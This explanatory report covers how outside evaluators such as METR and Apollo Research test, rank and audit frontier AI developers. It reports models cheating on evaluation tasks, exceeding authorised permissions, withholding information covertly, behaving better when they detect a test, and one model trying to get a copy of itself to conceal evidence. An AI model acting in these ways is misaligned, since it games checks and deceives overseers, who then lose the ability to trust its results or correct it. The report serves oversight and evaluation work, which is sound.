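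Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, caused a deeper problem. METR had begun to explore how models were likely to behave in practice, rather than what they could do. It found that models typically recognize when they are being tested and behave better as a result. METR considered building highly realistic simulations but was unsure this would work. It also considered looking inside models for signs that they were thinking about being tested, and helping companies track and investigate bad behavior in real use.

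Only the last of these avoids the problem entirely, and it requires records that developers hold. Evaluation awareness is therefore a good explanation for why METR and Apollo both want access inside the companies. A developer's own test team faces the same difficulty with its staged scenarios, so evaluation awareness isn't a sign that developers had become better at the outsiders' job. But it doesn't explain everything. METR had already argued in January 2025, in a post on its list of updates, that testing before public release was an inadequate framework because models can be dangerous while a company is still using them internally. Barnes gave a similar warning to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that hosts a podcast, about a large gap between what developers have internally and what anyone has properly overseen.

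Assessing a whole company deals with that gap better than testing one model on its release date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June said that periodic company assessments looked much more promising for judging the risk of misalignment. METR could do these assessments only because developers agreed. In 2023 OpenAI did not let METR's predecessor test the final GPT-4, but by early 2026 four companies were giving METR access to their most capable internal models. Of the conditions on METR's 2024 list, access has changed most visibly.

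### Incidents, laws and money

The Hugging Face incident affected what outsiders did in the second half of 2026. METR investigated it, and METR's president and Apollo's chief executive testified to the US Senate on September 30. Apollo also used it to argue for embedded evaluators, saying that the dangerous behavior had arisen well before the end of development, so a test of the finished model would have come too late. But METR had announced its company assessments nine months before it published the investigation, and Apollo had wanted deeper access since 2023. The incident probably affected the developers more. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, agreed to host Apollo's pilot. Embarrassment may have made it more willing, though it had already worked with Apollo for years.

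New laws explain less of the change, at least for METR and Apollo. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. European rules also led to FAR.AI's current work for the AI Office. Kahn reported in January 2026 that the United States, where METR is based, still had no federal regulation of AI. Both METR's plan for company assessments and Apollo's monitoring team date from that month or earlier. Interest from the US government did lead Apollo to open its Washington office, which it expected to advise on government purchasing and national security.

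Money best explains why Apollo builds products. Apollo said in January 2026 that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It became a company with a public-benefit mission and raised investment specifically to build products. Its founders had considered a for-profit route in 2023, with services that included auditing, attacking models to find weaknesses, and interpretability tools. They did not list monitoring software for coding agents, which had little market until companies began using such agents widely.

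METR first proposed to assess whole companies in November 2025, when it was still asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which would pay for risk assessments and incident investigations, among other things.

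## How are models from different developers compared?

To compare models from several companies, a tester gives them the same tasks and scores the results by the same rules. METR compares models' ability by measuring how long a task each can complete. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared models' honesty by testing for covert behavior. Both methods can reveal large differences, but when two models score close together, their order often depends on the software the tester puts around them and on what the tester counts as a success.

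### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are hard to compare, because a model that gets 70% on an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that gets 40% on a hard one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale, the time each one takes a skilled person.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. These professionals start with little background on the task, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that a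 new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

METR then connects the model to a program that gives it tools and keeps it working through many steps. Staff first use a few practice tasks to choose a program that suits the model and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check the results for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

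The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR looks for the values of h and b that best match the model's record.

In this invented example, Model A has a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 1. Model B has a horizon of 90 minutes and b = 0.5, so its success rate falls more slowly.

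| Time a person needs | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 71% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 46% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 38% |

Model B has the longer 50% horizon, but Model A is the better choice for anyone who needs a model to succeed 80% of the time. Model A reaches that rate on 15-minute tasks, while Model B reaches it only on tasks of about six minutes. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons.

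A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The figures, and how firm they are

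The 2025 figures below come from the forum user tdko, who reported METR's results at the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says only that Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information.

| Model | Developer | 50% time horizon | Year |
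|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 39 minutes | 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 80 minutes | 2025 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 90 minutes | 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Roughly 11 hours | 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 11.3 hours, very uncertain | 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | About a work week | 2026 |

METR changed its tasks over this period, so the fairest comparisons are between models closest in date. The last figure follows a November 2026 update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks because the old set could no longer measure the best models. In May METR had warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the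 model could do. Two models that complete nearly every task in a set will get similar scores even if one is much better.

The human times for long tasks are a weak point. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the others. According to Faisal, most human times in the November set are estimates too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated that a plausible systematic error in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

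Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans may not change how models rank. If METR thinks every task is twice as long as it really is, every model's horizon doubles and their order stays the same. Errors that affect some models more than others are worse for a ranking. For example, in March METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

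The size of a gap between models' time horizons can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get little harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

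### Testing for covert behavior

Apollo Research and OpenAI compared what models tend to do, which is harder to measure than ability. A scheming model would hide its goals, so the researchers looked for covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. One example would be an agent finding a serious fault and knowingly leaving it out of its report.

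OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behavior consistent with scheming in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It gives rates only for OpenAI's two models, 13% for o3 and 8.7% for o4-mini, so it doesn't show which company's model was worst. All four models are now well behind the most capable ones, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

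OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules ban covert actions and require the model to report any violation. If the model can't comply, it must refuse the task and alert a person. Other researchers built the test scenarios separately, with different methods, because good behavior on the training examples would have proved little. The 26 tests contained more than 180 scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, to 0.4% for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini.

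That figure probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use. In conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, the same training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the second was smaller. One likely reason is that the models behave better when they think they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed thoughts about being tested and less common if they added them. The new training had also made the models more aware of being tested. Ordinary training to make models more capable had the same effect, which suggests that the problem will grow.

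Evaluation awareness can reverse a ranking. Suppose Model C acts covertly in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test and never when it does, and that it suspects half the time. A tester will measure 5%. Model D acts covertly in 6% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and it suspects only a tenth of the time. It will score 5.4%. Model C looks slightly better in the test but would behave worse in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognize. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

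A very low rate is therefore difficult to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may have better judgment, or it may be better at recognizing this kind of test, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI compared Astra only with its own earlier model. An outsider running the same test on Google's and Anthropic's models could at least show whether a score of zero was unusual.

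### What makes a comparison unfair

An AI agent consists of a model and the software that gives it tools, stores its earlier work and controls when it stops. Changing the software can affect results more than changing the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark organization's standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps and compressed long conversations, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. The runs also used different reasoning settings, so the software may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher score.

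Testers can run every model in the same software or run each in the software that suits it best. If the software is the same, any difference in scores comes from the models, but software designed around one company's model may hold back another's. Scores from each company's own software are closer to what customers get, but a good score may be due to the software rather than the model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) took the second approach for coding, running OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models in their makers' own tools. For each model, METR chooses either general-purpose software or the developer's own.

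Unequal elicitation causes similar trouble. If a tester spends two weeks adjusting the setup for one model and two days on another, the first will probably have an advantage. Developers can help, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to running its coding software, but a company that doesn't cooperate won't get that benefit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result of 39 minutes surprised tdko, who thought the model was otherwise very good. Poor elicitation could explain the result, but so could a real weakness at long coding tasks, since tdko added that the model had never stood out on a well-known coding benchmark.

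A safeguard can also lower a score, because a model that refuses a hacking task fails it even if it could have done it. Testers need a version without safeguards to measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, but should leave them on to measure what an ordinary user can get from it. A ranking that mixes the two kinds of score doesn't measure either properly. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 "with fallback", meaning that the safeguards could pass some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's figure of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol was for the model without its usual safeguards.

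Evaluators also have unequal access to models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide the full text from customers. For the covert-behavior tests, OpenAI let Apollo read the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. Apollo could therefore search it for signs of deliberate omission, which it could not do as well for a rival model whose reasoning stayed hidden. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

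This can penalize a company for sharing its model's reasoning. If METR can read the reasoning, it will catch more of the model's cheating and mark more of its runs as failures. A model that cheats just as often, but whose developer hides its reasoning, will get a higher score.

Testers increasingly use AI models as judges. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and then several people check the flagged runs. A judge from the same company as the model it grades might be too lenient. Human reviewers can clear a model that the judge wrongly flagged, but they are less likely to notice cheating that the judge failed to flag.

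### The model that cheated too much to measure

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much one of these choices can change a result. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and the model's full reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire METR had used in its assessment of whole companies.

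When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested using the same agent program. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. METR cautioned that the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between models may come from the test.

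METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, but it could also count the run as a success, because the model did reach the answer, or exclude it. This choice made a very large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in three attempts, cheating in four and failing in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the cheating runs are excluded.

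| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Throw the run out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If the model appears to pass most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve doesn't drop to 50% until task lengths far beyond any METR tested. Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for the resulting estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

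METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best models already available. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. These conclusions seem reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to them.

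METR also found some reassurance in the misbehavior. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that a company able to catch this behavior would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehavior, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This argument depends on whether a company that catches careless misbehavior would also catch skilled concealment. METR accepted this limit and wrote that a test before release could not resolve the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

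### Who approved the text

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR said that both sides understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

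In the published post, METR reported that OpenAI's model cheated more than any other it had tested in the same way, which suggests that OpenAI did not use the review to protect its image. The legal right still matters, though. METR could freely publish whatever depended only on information that had become public, which would cover much of the testing once customers had the model. But its favorable view of OpenAI's monitoring rested on private information about incidents, so readers cannot check it.

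Anthropic had a more direct role in the text about Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) says it wrote the first draft of a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version. Anthropic did not pay for the work.

METR lists three of its 2025 evaluations of Chinese models as having "no company involvement". Two covered DeepSeek models, and the third covered both DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba could edit the findings or withhold them.

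Without the developers' cooperation, METR could not ask about incidents inside the companies or see how they monitored their models. It also had to find a hosting service that would run an open model correctly and keep no record of METR's private tasks. A faulty service could lower the model's score, and no one from the developer would be checking for such errors. METR could test these models only after their release, so the results could not affect the decision to release them.

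METR's approach to the Chinese models is attractive for a simple ranking by ability because it needs no developer's permission and can treat every public model alike. But with this approach, METR might have caught less of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because it would not have seen the model's full reasoning, and it would have known nothing about OpenAI's internal incidents.

### How much weight a ranking can bear

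The leading models are now close enough that organizations disagree about which is best. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported scores on this index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis placed Fable 5.1 ahead on both of its indices, by 70 to 67 for coding and by five points for general intelligence. It also put GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol on general intelligence, while Epoch had Astra four points ahead. These results could all be right, because each index weights skills differently.

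A high rank on an index does not guarantee good practical work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index at the time.

METR likewise found in its November update that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When it asked models to design new evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

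Time horizons are an even poorer guide to how much real work a model can do alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The extrapolations are not METR's claims, and METR has long warned that agents do worse on messy work than on its tidy tasks. Time horizons could still rank models correctly if they are too long by about the same factor for every company, as these two ratios suggest.

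METR's list of horizons also leaves out some important models. In mid-2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, because METR has limited staff and prioritizes evaluations that help it assess risks from autonomous AI. Readers therefore can't infer how capable a model is from its absence.

Even a reliable ranking by ability would not rank models by safety, since a more capable model can do more harm if it misbehaves or someone misuses it, but it can still help with decisions about safety. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly on whether it was much more capable than models already in use, because a model that is no more capable is less likely to bring a new danger. That reasoning assumes the existing models are safe enough, and it does not work for a model that is clearly ahead of all the others.

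## How do outsiders audit a developer's safety claims?

A ranking compares models with one another, but it can't establish whether a developer is right that its model is safe enough to use. An auditor has to start from that claim and look for evidence, most of which the developer holds. The audit's findings therefore depend largely on what the developer lets the auditor see.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information and time. Model access ranges from typing questions and reading answers to examining the model's internal workings and retraining it. Information includes the training data and the developer's own test results. Evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet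 4.5.

An auditor can have a lot of one kind of access and little of another. METR spent eleven weeks on an assessment at Anthropic in 2026 and saw a great deal of private data, but it could not freely use the company's unreleased models.

### Reviewing a written argument

In the simplest kind of audit, the developer explains in writing why it thinks a risk is low, and an outsider checks the argument for flaws. METR first did this in October 2025, with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. Anthropic also shared other private evidence. Both organizations revised their documents during the process.

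METR thought this review came much closer than earlier practice to the scrutiny it wanted for developers. But it said its methods would not have worked if the developer had tried to game the review. A reviewer working from documents the company chose can spot a bad inference much more easily than a missing document.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and that some misbehavior might have gone unnoticed. If either concern is right, the model may misbehave more than Anthropic found.

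METR (2026) was much more critical in May. It reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of 16 employees about their use of its model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

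Sixteen people are too few to rule out much, even in a well-designed survey. If all 16 had been chosen at random and had said that the model could not do a junior colleague's job, as many as 17% of the staff might still disagree, because a sample of 16 would miss a group of that size about one time in twenty. A larger sample would fix this problem, but not the framing.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. Anthropic's report also relied on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic and tried to mark where the evidence had affected its conclusions. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

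The public version of Anthropic's next report, released in August, described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

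Few readers would have guessed from the public wording that the estimate was so close to two. METR could see the discrepancy only because it had both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by that date. The review came out more than three months later, so it was more useful for judging Anthropic's reasoning than for influencing what it did with those models.

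METR has also reviewed a developer's experiments rather than its finished argument. It recommended changes to OpenAI's tests of the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. In October 2025, METR published details of its recommendations and how OpenAI had followed them up. A reviewer who sees only the final report can point out that a test was weak, but an early review can improve the test before the developer relies on it.

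### Measuring the claim independently

On the same day as its November review, METR published its own measurement of how much faster Anthropic was working. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) focuses on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving compared with the past, and how much of any change was due to AI.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

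The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. METR divided the score's growth rate since October 2025 by its growth rate between March 2024 and October 2025. For example, if the score had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year in the later one, the ratio would be 1.9.

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
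|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, which would favor the lower figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing them with those companies' models could understate its progress, which would favor the higher figure. Anthropic's models also complete a growing share of the tasks in these benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

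METR was less certain about AI's contribution, guessing that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, it makes an extra year's worth of progress each year, and AI would account for about 0.8 years of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The figures cover tasks with clear instructions, and it is uncertain how far they apply to other work.

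AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That matches METR's central judgment but omits how wide the range was. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, called the finding significant despite its limitations and noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress.

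Readers of METR's published text had to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

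That reason is believable, because a company's methods for speeding up research are among its most valuable secrets. But a reader deciding whether the acceleration will continue would most want to see those methods.

Anthropic also dropped part of the audit midway. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but had not yet reached a conclusion. The public learned a lot about how fast Anthropic was moving, but has no independent figure for how much of its computing power goes to safety.

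METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### Investigating an incident

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let outsiders examine records that developers normally keep private. It invited METR's three investigators to its offices and gave them access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had exchanged, and to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning.

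OpenAI initially planned for METR's investigators to visit for two days, from July 29 to 31. After METR sent a first report, OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and to let them run more experiments. METR noted in a second report that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set during a third visit on August 15 and 16. METR had no power to demand this access or data, but it got more of both by pointing out what was missing.

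Three people still could not read everything in six days, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 through July 13. The investigators had seven questions to answer, including what happened and in what order, how the agents worked together, why they took part, and whether they tampered with the records of their actions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's internal inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat.

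The questions were therefore mostly about the agents rather than OpenAI. METR could establish a good deal about what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner or had fixed the problem. A regulator or an injured company would probably ask those two questions first.

In July, METR described what a thorough investigation of an AI agent's misbehavior would need. According to The Decoder, the investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they could also have a model trained without certain data to see whether the behavior disappears. This would help explain why a model misbehaved. METR also saw value in narrower early investigations because they could give the public basic facts sooner.

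OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. The two sides also negotiated how to describe the redactions. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted it in the text.

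OpenAI's influence went beyond confidential information. METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. METR also acknowledged that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgment during drafting. It stood by its conclusions. Although readers can check some of those conclusions against the published quotations, they can't know how an investigator unconcerned about future access would have phrased them.

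### Examining how a model was trained

METR's investigators arrived after something had gone wrong, but Apollo Research wants outsiders to look for problems while a developer is still training a model. It argues that a test of the finished model will miss scheming if the model is careful about when it misbehaves and researchers cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. An earlier version may be easier to catch because it may not yet have learned to hide its intentions.

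Apollo is unsure how likely it is that signs of scheming would appear during training and later vanish. If they did, testing only the final version would come too late to catch them. Scheming might also develop in a way that nobody could detect at any stage, and then reviewing the training would not help.

Apollo's proposed training-run assessment has three levels. The lightest consists of tests on checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. An evaluator would look for signs such as good behavior that the model puts on only to get through training, or a desire for power. The evaluator could send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or the developer could let the evaluator question the checkpoints directly. Direct questioning is more useful because the evaluator can base each question on earlier answers.

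In a data inspection, the evaluator also examines the model's training data, including example answers, exercises and the model's attempts at them. This can reveal whether the developer accidentally rewarded scheming. A checkpoint that schemes in an artificial test is worrying, but it would be more serious if the model had schemed in its real training exercises and been repeatedly rewarded for it. If the behavior comes from one faulty set of examples, that set is fairly easy to remove, but a weak pressure across hundreds of exercises is much harder to fix.

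A process review examines the developer's decisions. Suppose its staff notice alarming thoughts in a model's written reasoning and add training examples with nicer reasoning. The thoughts disappear, then return in another form, and the staff add more examples. Each response may be sensible, but after enough rounds the company may have taught the model to hide its thoughts rather than change them. A record of what the staff saw and how they responded would let a reviewer notice this pattern. Nobody yet knows how much such correction is too much, which Apollo considers the biggest problem with process reviews.

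Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets, and Apollo's answer depends on the type of secret. Some information is valuable only in bulk. To use invented numbers, a rival might need a billion words of a model's reasoning to copy the model by training on them. If the developer keeps the data on its own computers and lets only 100,000 words leave each day, stealing a billion would take more than 27 years. Such limits would protect most of the reasoning that evaluators need for checkpoint tests.

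Limits on data can't protect an idea that fits in a sentence, such as a new training method, once an evaluator has learned it. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Data inspections carry a higher risk of leaking such ideas because an evaluator has to understand the training method to make sense of the data.

| Method | What the evaluator sees | Main ways to limit leaks |
|---|---|---|
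| Checkpoint tests | Unfinished versions of the model and their reasoning | Developer's own computers, limits on data leaving them |
| Data inspections | Training examples, exercises, rewards and the model's attempts | A small slice of data, an old training run, or automated searches that return only scores |
| Process reviews | A record of problems and the developer's responses | A standard log, with redactions if necessary |

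For a data inspection, Apollo suggests comparing two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently. The developer would share only the data it used between them. The evaluator could also write instructions for an AI model to search the data. The developer would run the model and return the results as scores. But Apollo thinks evaluators will almost certainly need to read some of the raw data to write good instructions.

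These protections can make it easier for a developer to cheat. When a developer runs the tests itself, an outsider has to trust that it used the right checkpoints and returned all the results. A log of its decisions contains only what its staff wrote down. Apollo still recommends that developers try the tests they can run themselves right away. This would be a reasonable first step for an honest company, but the results would be weak evidence if the developer were willing to cheat.

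The evaluator's own security also matters. METR (2026) sorts private information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But in August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models earlier that year and later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

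Unlike a test just before release, a training-run assessment need not delay a product, because the evaluators can work while training continues.

### Working inside the developer

Embedded evaluators, who spend weeks or months inside a developer, can also examine how the company handles its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that how dangerous a model is depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Outsiders can't learn much about those procedures by testing the finished product.

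In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

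Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when making decisions.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model would undermine the company's control over it:

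1. Training gave the model no incentive to do so.
2. Demanding tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It has never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, someone would notice.

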